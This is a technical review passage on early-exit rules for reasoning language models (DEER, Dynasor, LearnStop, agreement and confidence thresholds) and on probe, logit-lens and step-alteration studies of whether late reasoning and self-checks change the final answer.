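The effect is easy to miss in an average. On MATH-500, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B resumed its reasoning after a DEER exit on 99 problems and got 91 of them right. When its attention to the marker was increased, it got 79 of them right. Its score on the other 401 problems rose from 346 to 359, so the total barely changed, from 437 to 438. Koh and colleagues attribute the loss on the 99 problems to exits that came too early, which the resumed reasoning had partly made up for. It remains unclear how much of that reasoning was checking and how much was completing unfinished work.

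More attention to the marker raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy by more than five points with either method, so some of what models write after a forced exit hurts accuracy. A simpler remedy for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B with DEER was to insert a phrase announcing the answer just before the marker, which nearly eliminated second markers and raised accuracy from 73.3% to 74.6%. Banning the second marker made things worse because the model kept reasoning without it and wrote much longer replies.

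Resumption may also explain some of the large losses in the audit by Nguyen and colleagues. They allowed only 2,048 tokens for the reply after an exit, so a model that resumed for 4,000 tokens would reach the limit before answering, and the question would count as wrong. Qwen3.5-4B resumed most often and also had DEER's largest losses on mathematics and factual questions, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

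### Exit rules against a fixed budget

A method can save tokens compared with full thinking and still be no better than cutting every trace at the same length. Dong and colleagues compared the two using the procedure described in the previous section, which limits the share of questions that an exit may lose. They tested four rules, each based on one signal: confidence in the trial answer, its entropy, a sudden rise in confidence, or the number of successive answers that agree. With the limit at 5%, the procedure picked the best rule for each of 15 combinations of model and benchmark. A fixed budget under the same limit saved more tokens in 13 of the 15.

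The problem is that a model is sometimes confident in a wrong answer that more reasoning would have corrected. To keep such losses under 5%, the procedure has to set a very strict threshold, so the rule stops few traces early. The trial answers were not the cause, since they added only 0.8% to 7.2% to the reasoning tokens. Dong and colleagues tested these signals in their own implementation, so the result doesn't rank DEER or Dynasor as originally built.

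LearnStop is a learned rule that combines eight features, including confidence, entropy and agreement. It saved 10 to 17 points more than the fixed budget on mathematics with the Qwen3 models, but 4 to 14 points less on MMLU-Pro. Much of the fixed budget's saving on MMLU-Pro came from questions that the model gets wrong even with full reasoning, which make up 18% to 41% of the benchmark, depending on the model. Cutting those traces short can't lose a right answer, and it doesn't show whether the model needs its checks on the questions it can solve.

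The ranking also depends on the limit, and in 8 of the 15 combinations the better policy changed at least once as the limit rose from 5% to 20%. The savings depend on how the operator runs the model. LearnStop's large saving for Qwen3-32B on GSM8K assumes, as the audit does, that the software can reuse its saved state with no overhead. The same rule saved nothing through a paid interface that charges for the whole trace each time the model continues from it. But on the researchers' own server, processing the trace again added at most 4% to the time per token, so the audit's assumption is reasonable for people who run a model themselves.

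Their transfer tests also help explain why the audit's losses were so much larger than those in the original papers. The rules that exceeded the loss limit on a new benchmark nearly always did so because they had been set on short, easy problems and stopped too early on long, hard ones. When they moved policies for Qwen3-8B from GSM8K to MATH-500, the fixed budget lost 22.6% of all questions and LearnStop lost 21.6%, against a limit of 5%. Using a published exit rule with its default threshold is much like moving a rule between benchmarks. An operator may not notice the losses, since a lost answer looks like any other and the full trace that would have given the right one does not exist.

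### The hardest benchmarks

In a July 2026 version of their paper, Dong and colleagues set a looser limit of 15% and also tested the Qwen3 models on 90 AIME problems. On AIME and GPQA-Diamond, the procedure could not certify any exit rule that saved a useful amount, so it fell back to full reasoning.

It is tempting to read this as proof that hard problems need every token, but the benchmarks were too small to show it. The test added a safety margin to the measured loss:

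> margin = √( ln(K/δ) / 2n )

Here n is the number of questions used to set the rule, K is the number of candidate rules, and δ is the accepted chance of error, 5%. With 36 AIME questions, the margin is 20 points even with a single candidate, so a rule that lost no answers would still have failed the 15% limit.

Another weakness of the AIME runs is that about 68% of the problems had no right answer at any checkpoint. Qwen3-8B scored only 31% with full reasoning, less than half its AIME scores in Kang and colleagues' tests. Its traces averaged about 7,500 tokens in total, fewer than it needed to reach a first answer in those tests, so many probably ended before the model had an answer to check.

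The November version uses a sharper statistical test and drops AIME. Even a rule that loses nothing needs at least 59 questions to pass a 5% limit under this test, so one year's AIME has too few questions to certify any early exit. GPQA-Diamond provides 99 questions for setting the rule, and the procedure certified small savings there. The fixed budget saved 4.0% of tokens with Qwen3-8B and 4.7% with Qwen3-32B, while LearnStop saved 11.0% and 19.2%.

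The fixed budget probably saves so little on GPQA-Diamond because the models reach some right answers very late. On one in ten of the questions they eventually got right, the models settled on the right answer only after 5,800 to 7,500 tokens, compared with 2,000 to 3,100 on MMLU-Pro. A single budget has to be long enough for those questions, even though the models could have safely stopped much sooner on most of the others.

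## Does a settled answer mean that the rest of the trace is idle?

The argument that late checks are wasted rests largely on Liu and Wang's observation that trial answers usually stop changing well before the trace ends. If nothing after that point affects the result, the model could have stopped there.

A "settled" answer can be one that never changed again, which is known only in hindsight, or one that has stayed the same for a while, which is all an exit rule can check as the model writes. In the first case, the rest of the trace is idle in that instance by definition. In the second, the answer may still change, and the heavy losses of Liu and Wang's own agreement rule on MATH-500 suggest that staying the same for a while is a poor guide to whether it will.

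### A search through 3,520 agreement rules

Their rule might have been badly tuned. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, therefore searched for any agreement rule that saves tokens without losing much accuracy. They ran R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B three times each on MATH-500, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024, giving 18 combinations of model, benchmark and run. In each run, the model wrote one complete trace per problem. It then gave trial answers at points along the fixed trace, as often as every 64 tokens. The trial answers never went back into the trace, so the researchers could compare all the rules on the same reasoning.

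Mo and colleagues varied how many of the latest trial answers a stopping rule uses, from 1 to 30, and whether 60%, 80% or all of them must match. They also varied the spacing of the trial answers, the minimum length before a stop, and whether to ignore answers that have the wrong form or come with words such as "wait". These combinations gave 3,520 rules.

Before looking at the results, they fixed three acceptance gates and recorded them in their own project files, not with an outside registry. Each gate sets a maximum accuracy loss and a minimum saving, and requires the rule to save tokens in at least 70% or 80% of the 18 combinations.

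| Gate | Largest loss allowed (points) | Smallest saving allowed | Smallest loss among agreement rules that saved this much (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 1.0 | 10% | 2.7 |
| Balanced | 2.0 | 20% | 6.2 |
| Token-efficient | 3.5 | 30% | 11.8 |

No rule passed any gate. Only 40 rules kept the loss within one point, and the best of them saved 0.2% of the tokens. These figures include the tokens spent on trial answers, but even excluding them, the best saving was 2.1%.

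The test was harsh, though. Mo and colleagues applied the gates to a development set with a fifth of the problems, and gave each of the 18 combinations equal weight. An AIME combination had only six problems, against 100 for MATH-500, so losing one correct AIME answer lowered the average by 0.93 points, almost the full point that the conservative gate allowed. With all problems weighted equally, 634 rules stayed within one point, and the best saved 9.1%, just short of the required 10%. The result also depended on the choice of problems. On the larger training set, 478 rules passed the conservative gate, and 364 of those also passed on the test set, but none passed on the development set.

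A published rule did far worse than the best of these. Mo and colleagues ran Dynasor-CoT with its released settings, which stop a trace after three matching trial answers. It stopped almost every trace and saved 77% of the tokens on one model and 90% on the other, but accuracy fell by 56 and 70 points. Yang and colleagues had found small losses for the same method, but with much smaller savings. The spacing of the trial answers may explain much of the difference. With a trial answer every 64 tokens, three matching answers span only 128 tokens, which is hardly enough for the model to revise its answer.

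### Answers given on demand

Mo and colleagues argue that a model produces an answer whenever it is prompted for one, whether or not it has worked one out. On one MATH-500 problem, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave 37 as its trial answer ten times in a row. A rule requiring three matching answers would have stopped it at token 256 and submitted 37, but the complete trace reached the correct answer, 46.

Other traces show more plainly that the repeated answer came from the prompt. One problem asks for a cosine whose value is −24/25. The model's trial answer was 0 for the first 27 requests, almost half of the trace. Even under a rule that requires 24 matching answers, the model would have submitted 0. Another problem asks what fraction of two feet is three inches. The trial answer was "D" for more than two thirds of the trace, as if the question were multiple choice, and the right answer, 1/8, appeared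 only at the last request.

Mo and colleagues took 1,500 traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH-500 and looked for the first point at which three successive trial answers matched without any hedging words. They found one in 1,477 traces. The answer at that point was right 50.5% of the time, while the final answers of the same traces were right 90.7% of the time. Across all 18 combinations, half of the first agreements came within the first tenth of the trace. Those early agreements were right 27.5% of the time, compared with 85.2% for the complete traces.

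Mo and colleagues say that agreement among trial answers does track correctness once a trace has finished, but their figures support this only weakly. When the last five trial answers matched, the model was right 90.4% of the time, about the same as its accuracy overall. When all the trial answers in a trace matched, accuracy was 97.8%, but this happened in only 186 traces, presumably on the easiest problems.

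They also asked for a trial answer at the same point in the same trace with two different wordings. If the model had already reached an answer, the wording should hardly matter. The two wordings produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of the trace and 16% of the time in the final third. Overall, their shares of right answers differed by less than one percentage point. Early trial answers therefore depend heavily on the wording of the request, and repeating the same wording many times does not reveal this.

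For a closer look at the errors, two people labelled all 134 cases in which one test run had stopped on a wrong answer:

| What the model was doing when it stopped | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It had not yet arrived at an answer | 76 | 56.7% |
| It had settled on a wrong answer | 33 | 24.6% |
| It was filling in the format, as with "D" | 25 | 18.7% |

A more cautious rule would probably give different shares. This run used a short window of agreement and stopped every trace at 3,072 tokens, and unfinished answers are especially common under those conditions.

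Most of these stops therefore cut off the reasoning that leads to a first answer rather than a check of that answer. Only the 33 cases in which the model had settled on a wrong value resemble first answers that verification might have corrected.

### What the stops cut off

Requiring more matching answers makes a stop safer but later. Mo and colleagues measured this trade-off on all 3,420 traces from the two models, changing only the number of answers that must match. The software prompted the model for a trial answer every 128 tokens.

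| Matching answers required | Stops on an answer that the trace later left | Tokens saved | Wrong answers that would have become right | Right answers that would have been lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.3% | 91.8% | 1,751 | 41 |
| 3 | 33.7% | 75.9% | 879 | 47 |
| 12 | 10.6% | 32.0% | 155 | 57 |
| 24 | 7.0% | 12.9% | 42 | 40 |
| 30 | 7.2% | 8.2% | 30 | 39 |

Requiring 12 matching answers means that the trial answer must stay the same through about 1,400 tokens of further reasoning. Still, among the traces that finished within the token limit, 216 were stopped at an answer that the model would later have changed. In 155 of these, it would have changed a wrong answer to the right one, in 16 a right answer to a wrong one, and in 45 one wrong answer to another. The table's figure of 57 is higher than 16 because it also counts traces that hit the token limit. Mo and colleagues score those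 as wrong, so stopping one earlier at a right answer counts as a gain.

The imbalance of 155 to 16 arises partly because about 93% of the finished traces ended with the right answer, so stopping early had far more chances to lose a right answer than to prevent a wrong one. Mo and colleagues acknowledge this and base their argument on the 155 corrections, not on the ratio.

The 32% saving came with 155 lost corrections and 57 gains, a net loss of 98 answers in 3,420, or 2.9 points. Most of the gains came from traces that were running out of room.

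The most cautious rules do better by the same arithmetic. A rule that requires 24 matching answers has a net loss of two answers in 3,420 and still saves 13%. This is consistent with the empty gates, which gave the small competition sets equal weight and used only the development problems. Agreement can therefore support a modest saving when most of the problems are like those in MATH-500, but not the large savings that make the idea attractive.

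### Why DEER passed the same gates

Mo and colleagues tested DEER with the same procedure to find out whether the problem was agreement or early exit in general. DEER stops when the model is confident in a trial answer, and they tested a version that submits the trial answer itself. This version passed all three gates. With a confidence threshold of 0.995, it saved 28.2% of the tokens and lost 0.33 points.

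They then separated the two ways DEER differs from an agreement rule: what it measures and where. The table gives the largest saving each version achieved while losing at most one point.

| Signal | Trial answers at fixed intervals | Trial answers where DEER asks for them |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.2% | 3.9% |
| Confidence | 13.9% | 28.3% |

Both differences help, but the signal matters more, probably because a model can give the same placeholder many times while assigning it only a moderate probability. Agreement alone doesn't reflect that probability. In the parallelogram trace that Yang and colleagues printed, for instance, the early wrong answer had a confidence of only 0.73.

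Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *Stop When Reasoning Converges* when they tested their method, PUMA, with parts removed. PUMA asks for trial answers only when a step in the trace largely repeats the one before it. It then stops if two such answers match and the model is highly confident in them. With PUMA, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B averaged 60.2% accuracy over five benchmarks, compared with 58.0% for full traces. Dropping the agreement test lowered accuracy to 57.3%, and dropping the confidence test lowered it to 53.7%. PUMA also shortened the traces by 35.6%, but more than a third of this saving depended on a fallback that ends long, repetitive traces. Most of the traces the fallback ended would have reached wrong answers anyway, so that part of the saving provides little evidence about checks on problems the model can solve.

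DEER's success under the gates seems to conflict with the audit by Nguyen and colleagues, where it lost accuracy on mathematics and science with all five models, by up to 11.6 points. Much of the conflict disappears once the threshold is taken into account. The audit used DEER's default of 0.95, as most outside tests do, including those by Koh and colleagues and in *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026). Mo and colleagues tried 14 thresholds, including these:

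| Confidence threshold | Change in accuracy (points) | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | +0.06 | 20.8% |
| 0.995 | −0.33 | 28.2% |
| 0.99 | −1.03 | 29.6% |
| 0.97 | −2.75 | 31.9% |
| 0.95 | −5.87 | 34.8% |
| 0.90 | −11.43 | 42.6% |

At its default threshold, DEER fails all three gates, and its loss of 5.87 points falls in the middle of the audit's range. Lowering the threshold from 0.995 to 0.95 saves only 6.6% more of the tokens and loses another 5.5 points.

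Yang and colleagues reported that thresholds from 0.90 to 0.97 gave nearly the same results, which is hard to reconcile with this table. One possible reason is that their version has the model write a new reply after the exit. Some models keep reasoning in that reply and make up for exiting too early, which they can't do in a version that submits the trial answer.

Results also differ between models, so the threshold isn't the whole explanation. Min and colleagues ran DEER on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and lost only 0.1 points on average while saving 21.5% of the tokens. On a Llama-based model from Nvidia, the same method lost 3.1 points and used 31% more tokens than full reasoning because it prompted so many trial answers.

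The tasks differ too. Mo and colleagues' tuned thresholds also held up on two held-out models, gaining 0.24 points on one and losing 0.67 on the other. But both models come from the same DeepSeek family as one of the two used for tuning, and all the problems were competition mathematics. The audit covered newer models from other families, as well as science, code and factual questions. Min and colleagues also tested a wider range of tasks, and DEER lost 7.6 points on code with the Nvidia model and 14.5 on one set of questions about images. The two results are therefore compatible. An operator who tunes DEER on similar models and problems can save about a quarter of the tokens with almost no loss of accuracy, but one who applies the default to something new may lose a lot of accuracy.

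### Stopping points chosen in hindsight

Much of the evidence for wasted reasoning comes from exit points chosen in hindsight. Some of them, like Liu and Wang's convergence point, use the model's own final answer. Min and colleagues likewise report that five models wrote 41% to 52% of their tokens after reaching their final answer. The objection to TERMINATOR's flat curve applies here too, since every check that corrected an answer comes before the cut and stays in the trace. The percentages measure the share of tokens a perfect exit rule could save, not whether the checks were idle on average.

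Other exit points chosen in hindsight also use the true answer, as the audit's oracle does. Mo and colleagues calculated that stopping each trace at its first correct trial answer would raise accuracy by 2 to 5 points and cut token use by 40% to 80%. Stopping there can hardly lower accuracy, because any trace that ends correctly has a correct last trial answer. The gain comes from correct answers that the model would later have replaced with wrong ones and, as with the audit's oracle, from lucky guesses.

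A working exit rule has neither kind of knowledge. Suppose the trial answer has been 37 for the last ten requests. In some of these traces 37 is the final answer, and in others the model goes on to 46. An exit rule with hindsight can stop the first group and let the others continue. A rule that uses only the text so far must treat them all alike, so what matters is how often the answer changes after such a stretch, and whether the change corrects or spoils it. As with rescue and spoiling, the gain from continuing is the share of these traces that the rest corrects minus the share that it spoils.

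The rest of the trace corrected the answer in 155 (7.6%) of the 2,045 finished traces that the rule with 12 matching answers would have stopped, and spoiled it in 16 (0.8%). Continuing therefore raised accuracy on those traces by 6.8 points. In about nine of every ten, the remaining text changed nothing, and in hindsight it was idle. But agreement among the answers wasn't enough to tell those traces from the ones that would be corrected. A better signal can separate the two groups more cleanly, as DEER's did here, and some researchers look inside the model for a commitment boundary, a point after which its answer no longer changes.

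### Cutting the trace when the answer is right

In *Step Potential Advantage Estimation*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran what they call an oracle truncation test, and they present the result as direct support for the claim that continued checking is largely redundant and sometimes harmful. They used R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, with 16 responses to each. After every step of the trace, they calculated a score called the step potential. When the score passed 0.9, they ended the trace and had the model answer.

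| | Normal traces | Cut when the score passed 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 46.04% | 48.44% |
| Right-to-wrong rate | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| Average length in tokens | 13,765 | 12,931 |

The right-to-wrong rate is the paper's measure of spoiling. It counts traces in which the score passed 0.9 but the final answer was wrong.

The score combines two quantities:

> step potential = 1.5 × A × C + 0.5 × A − C

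C is the model's confidence in its trial answers, from 0 to 1. To get A, the software feeds the *true* answer to the model one token at a time and averages the probabilities that the model gives to those tokens. A model that is certain and right has A = 1 and C = 1, which gives a score of 1. If it is certain and wrong, A is close to 0 and the score is close to −1. When C is 1, the score passes 0.9 only if A is above 0.95, and when C is lower, A has to be higher still. The software therefore cuts a trace only when the model is almost sure to give the correct answer.

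This makes the fall in the right-to-wrong rate almost automatic. A trace counts as right-to-wrong only if its score has passed 0.9, and the test ends every such trace at that moment, when the model is about to write the right answer. The rate could have stayed above zero only if the model had switched to a different answer in its reply.

The gain in accuracy is more informative. The model gets 23 more answers right out of 960, which suggests that it sometimes abandons a correct solution. This gain of 2.4 points is roughly the most it could get from stopping as soon as it is confidently right. A trace with a wrong answer continues until the model finds the right one or stops, so the test removes the spoilings in the earlier identity and keeps all the rescues. No rule can do this without the true answer.

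Even with the true answer available, the cut saved only 6% of the tokens. In the responses that ended right, the model wrote about 1,500 tokens, a quarter of the trace, after the score first passed 0.9. But more than half of the responses ended wrong, and judging by the averages, these must have been about 20,000 tokens each. The score almost never passed 0.9 in them, so the test cut almost nothing from them. On AIME, this model uses most of its tokens on problems it fails to solve, not on checking answers that are already right.

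Wu and colleagues built the score for training, where the true answers are available, as they are not for a user's question. Without A, only the confidence C is left in the formula to guide the exit, much as in DEER.

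## Do measurements inside the model show that late passages do nothing?

Exit rules evaluate a trace by the answers the model gives when interrupted. Several groups have looked inside the model for the point where the answer becomes fixed. Most conclude that this point comes well before the trace ends, and that much of the later text, including double-checking, has little or no effect on the answer.

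Studies of whether late passages matter rely on three measurements. The first is to cut the trace after a given sentence, make the model answer at once, and record the answer or its probability. In the invented trace about multiples of 4 and 6, the probability of 33 might be 95% with a cut right after the first answer and 96% at the end, which would mean the two verification passages barely changed it. The second is to use a probe to predict the eventual answer from the model's activations (its hidden states) as it writes, which shows how predictable the answer is at that point. The third is to alter a step, such as changing "Eight runs reach 96" to "Eight runs reach 91", and check whether the answer changes.

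### How often the answer changes

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut each trace after every sentence and recorded the answer the model then gave. They counted a new answer only once it had lasted for several sentences. They report that Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 32% of queries and wrote 760 more tokens on average after the last change.

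Both figures average over very different tasks. The table gives the smoothed results.

| Task | Answer never changed, Qwen3-4B | Answer never changed, gpt-oss-20b | Tokens after the last change, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool from a list | 98.8% | 96.1% | 856 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 67.0% | 63.6% | 867 |
| Writing a search query | 63.0% | 97.3% | 107 |
| Mathematics with numerical answers | 23.5% | 14.6% | 1,193 |

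The record starts with the answer the model gives before any reasoning. Where that answer never changed, the whole trace did nothing in that instance. This was true of nearly every tool choice, but in mathematics the answer changed in about three quarters of Qwen3-4B's traces and 85% of gpt-oss-20b's.

The 760-token figure is close to the unweighted average of the last column. The token counts apparently leave out traces whose answer never changed, since counting all the tokens in those traces as late would raise the share of late tokens far above the reported 43% to 57%. For tool selection, excluding them leaves about a dozen traces out of 1,000.

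Even so, about half of Qwen3-4B's tokens in mathematics came after the last change. On three harder sets, including AIME 2026 and GPQA-Diamond, Datta and colleagues found shares of 32% to 67%. The last change can be identified only in hindsight, so these shares support only the claim that the later tokens did nothing in those particular runs. A probe that had to choose its exits without hindsight saved 500 tokens a query on multiple-choice and mathematics questions, and accuracy fell by less than 2%. When it saved 1,000 tokens, accuracy in mathematics fell by about 4%.

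### The commitment boundary

A change of answer is a coarse signal, because the model may become much more or less sure of the same answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, therefore tracked confidence. After each sentence of a trace, they closed the working-out, added a phrase that leads straight to a boxed answer, and measured the model's confidence p. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise:

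> rise at sentence i = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

If p for six successive sentences is 0.10, 0.15, 0.12, 0.91, 0.94 and 0.93, the boundary is the fourth sentence. The paper describes the reasoning after the boundary as epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it. The definition of p is slightly unclear, because the main text treats it as confidence in whichever answer the model would give, while an appendix treats it as the probability of the first token of the final answer.

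The researchers tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 4 26B on MATH-500, AIME 2025, GPQA-Diamond and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. In gpt-oss-20b's MATH-500 traces, confidence was mostly near its starting or final value. The largest rise in a trace was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary came after 13% to 23% of the tokens for Gemma and after 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b, so it depended more on the model than on the task.

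After the boundary, confidence stayed above the midpoint between its starting and final values in every trace analysed. Yet the models opened sentences with doubt words like "wait" and "but" about as often after the boundary as before it, which suggests that banning such words can't target only the idle passages.

To test the boundary further, Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME 2025 traces by adding or subtracting a whole number up to 5. They either kept the whole trace and altered only the part after the boundary, or cut the trace at the boundary and altered the part before it. The table shows how often the model still gave its original answer.

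| Share of numbers altered | Earlier part altered, later part removed | Later part altered, earlier part intact |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

They take the gap as evidence that the reasoning after the boundary has little to no impact on the answer.

### Weaknesses of the boundary test

The boundary is also an exit point chosen in hindsight, so a check that corrects a first answer falls before it and counts as meaningful reasoning. Only verification passages that did not change the answer can fall in the epiphenomenal part.

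About two fifths of gpt-oss-20b's MATH-500 traces included at least one confident trial answer that differed from the final one, according to counts in the paper's appendix. Some of these may have been placeholders that the model gave only because the software prompted it for an answer, but others were probably first answers that the model later corrected. Scalena and colleagues treat these traces as evidence that reasoning before the boundary matters.

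Under this definition, confidence could still have dipped and recovered afterwards. It never fell below the midpoint in these traces, which is evidence that the late re-checks didn't put the answer back in doubt.

The choice of traces also affects the results. The researchers dropped every trace whose question the model could answer correctly without reasoning. All of the reasoning in those traces may be idle, so this filter probably makes the idle share look smaller than it is across all questions. They also required the full trace to raise the probability of the correct answer by at least half. This must remove most traces that ended wrong, including those where a check spoiled a right answer or missed an error, so the remaining sample can't show whether later text helps or harms on average.

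The comparison in the table is also uneven. When the researchers altered the earlier part, they removed the later part, so no clean text remained that could repair the damage. When they altered the later part, the model still had a clean earlier part with everything it needed. A fairer test would alter the earlier part and leave the later part in place, because a check is meant to catch earlier errors. If the model then recovered its original answer, the later part would have been useful.

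The result for the later part is also less clear than the 95% suggests. Altering half of the numbers in that part changed 28% of the answers, although the model had already reached the original answer at the boundary. The model must therefore read this text and can change its answer because of it, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that late passages can do nothing. But this shows only that bad text after the boundary can do harm, not that good text there can correct an error.

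Scalena and colleagues also trained a probe to recognise the boundary as the model writes and used it as an exit rule. On MATH-500, the setting that exited earliest saved 39% of gpt-oss-20b's tokens and kept 89% of its accuracy, while one that waited longer saved 26% and kept 98%. On ZebraLogic, the rule saved only 6% of tokens, and accuracy fell from 97% to 86%. As with other exit rules, much of the loss probably comes from exiting in the wrong place.

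They also caution that late passages might still calibrate the model's confidence, help with a follow-up question or play a part in training, none of which their test measures.

### Reading the answer from activations

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's activations reveal its final answer before its text does. They tried to predict the answer partway through a trace in three ways. They used a probe to read the activations, forced the model to answer early, and had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and judge which option, if any, the model was heading for. They call the reasoning performative if the probe and the forced answers are accurate long before Gemini can identify the answer from the text.

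The experiments used DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on GPQA-Diamond and on MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of multiple-choice exam questions that mostly test recall. A simple probe on a single token's activations did little better than chance, averaging 32% accuracy for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux. A probe that combined the activations of all the tokens so far reached 88%. The same probe scored 28% when trained on random labels, so the answer was already encoded in the model's activations rather than computed by the probe.

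On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers matched the model's final choice with high accuracy from the first steps, while the reader reached similar accuracy only later. In one trace, DeepSeek-R1 went through all four options three times for a question about the term "New World Order". The probe was more than 90% confident in the eventual answer before the reasoning began, and its confidence did not change during the reasoning.

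On GPQA-Diamond, by contrast, all three methods started near chance with DeepSeek-R1 and improved together. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy grew over the trace, with a score of zero meaning that they grew at the same rate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. gpt-oss-120b scored 0.435 and 0.227, so a good deal of its reasoning on hard questions still looked performative. Part of the difference between the question sets may come from the probes, which the researchers trained on recall questions and applied to GPQA-Diamond unchanged, but forced answering gave similar results.

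These results support the claim that, for many recall questions, the reasoning had no effect on the answer in individual cases and probably little effect on average, since answers forced at the start mostly matched the final ones. But they concern the whole trace rather than late passages alone, and a question the model can answer from memory needs no working or checking.

Another of their examples shows that late passages can still change the answer. DeepSeek-R1 was asked what a line of code prints in Python 3. After the model had gone through the options, the probe assigned 90% confidence to an answer that would be right for Python 2. At step 38 the model identified the difference between the two versions and changed its answer, and the probe's prediction changed with it. A rule that stopped the reasoning at 90% confidence would have kept the wrong answer.

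The abstract reports that backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's belief. The paper's counts are less clear-cut. Boppana and colleagues separated out the recall traces in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout, which made up 215 of 522 for DeepSeek-R1. These traces had 0.020 such events per step, against 0.045 in the others. With the overall rate of 0.038, these figures imply that roughly 15% of the events occurred in the high-confidence traces. For gpt-oss-120b, the corresponding rates were 0.053 and 0.096.

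Within a trace, reflection did not consistently follow shifts in the model's belief, as measured by the probe. On recall questions, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered about twice as often just after a shift, but it did not on GPQA-Diamond, and the results depended heavily on how the researchers defined a shift. Reflection is therefore a moderately good sign that the model is unsettled on a question, but a single "Wait" is weak evidence that anything changed at that moment.

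### Right answers and "confabulated" steps

The logit lens is a simpler tool than a probe and needs no training data. It converts the hidden state at any layer directly into token probabilities. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used it to check, at each step of a trace, whether the probability of the correct answer was above 0.3. They also checked whether the correct answer had already appeared in the text. Across nine open models and seven benchmarks, the two checks agreed on 61.9% of steps. In 58.0% of the mismatches, the internal probability hardly changed during the step. They call these confabulated steps and interpret them as text written after the model has committed to an answer.

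This measure tracks the correct answer, not the model's own. If a model settles on 34 when the answer is 33, the probability of 33 stays low and 33 never appears in the text, so every step counts as a match. The measure therefore can't detect when a model has committed to a wrong answer, which is when a check would matter most. A mismatch can also occur when the correct answer is in the text but its internal probability stays low. The definition in the main text requires only a stable probability, so some confabulated steps may come before any commitment.

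Li and colleagues also found that cutting a trace at a confabulated step gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it at a random step. This comparison is weak because a random cut may come before the model has worked out the answer. In a better test, they replaced the confabulated steps with other text and left the rest of the trace in place. Accuracy changed by only 0.2 points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more.

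The replacement test is reasonable evidence that the selected steps did nothing on average. Its implications for verification passages are less clear. The researchers chose steps where the probability of the correct answer was stable, which would have excluded any step that changed it. Also, five of the nine models are ordinary chat models, which lack the training that produces long traces full of re-checks.

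### Altering one step at a time

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, propose the True Thinking Score, which measures how much a single step affects the answer. They change the numbers in a step slightly, make the model answer right after it, and compare the probability of the original final answer with and without the change. They do this twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in all the earlier steps altered as well:

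> score = ½ × ( |effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered| )

Suppose altering a step lowers the probability of the final answer from 0.90 to 0.88 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.60 to 0.10 when they are not. The score is ½ × (0.02 + 0.50) = 0.26. The step looks unnecessary when the earlier work is sound, but it can largely restore the answer when that work is wrong. For a verification passage, the second half of the score matters more, and it covers the case of altered earlier steps, which the boundary experiment did not test.

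Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On MATH, about 35% of the steps in traces from Kimi-K2.6, one of the largest open models, were decorative. The share was nearly 60% for Qwen3.6-35B and nearly 30% for Nvidia's Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most decorative steps were intermediate calculations, but some were self-checks.

However, the score probably underrates early steps, because the model has to answer immediately after the step. For example, if the model had to answer right after "Multiples of 4: there are 25" in the invented trace, it might give 33 a probability of 5%, and it might give the same probability if the step said 27 instead of 25. The step would score zero even though the final answer depends on it. This may be one reason why later steps scored higher on average. Without an explanation like this, that finding fits poorly with the claim that late passages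 do nothing.

A check may also work by exposing a contradiction that sends the model back to find the mistake, as with the miscounted multiples of 6. If a test requires an answer immediately after the check, the model has no time to do this. A low score therefore shows only that the check didn't correct the answer by itself when errors were planted in the numbers. This comes closer than the other measurements to showing that checks are idle in principle, but it covers only one kind of mistake and one way of catching it.

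The researchers then used the score to prune traces. They removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces on MATH and had the model answer from what was left. Accuracy largely held up, but it fell quickly when they removed the highest-scoring steps instead. This is evidence that the low-scoring steps were idle on average, but the pruning happened after the model had written the whole trace. A reader can often find the result in a finished solution with half its lines deleted, particularly if the last lines remain, but the model may have needed the deleted lines to reach those last ones.

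Altering text may also exaggerate how much a model relies on it. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, had two small Qwen3 models follow chains of made-up facts and state each link. When they changed a link in the text, Qwen3-4B switched to the answer the new link implied in 88.2% of cases. When they left the text unchanged and replaced only the activations at that link with those from a run in which the fact was different, the answer switched in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when they replaced activations at a random position.

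They conclude that editing text overstates the role of a step by about 11 points. The 28% rate of changed answers in the boundary experiment may therefore be somewhat too high, since the model may have reacted to visibly inconsistent numbers. The tasks differ too much for the correction to apply exactly, but subtracting 11 points would still leave 17%. Every link in these chains is necessary, so the high figures mainly confirm that such tests can detect a step that matters.

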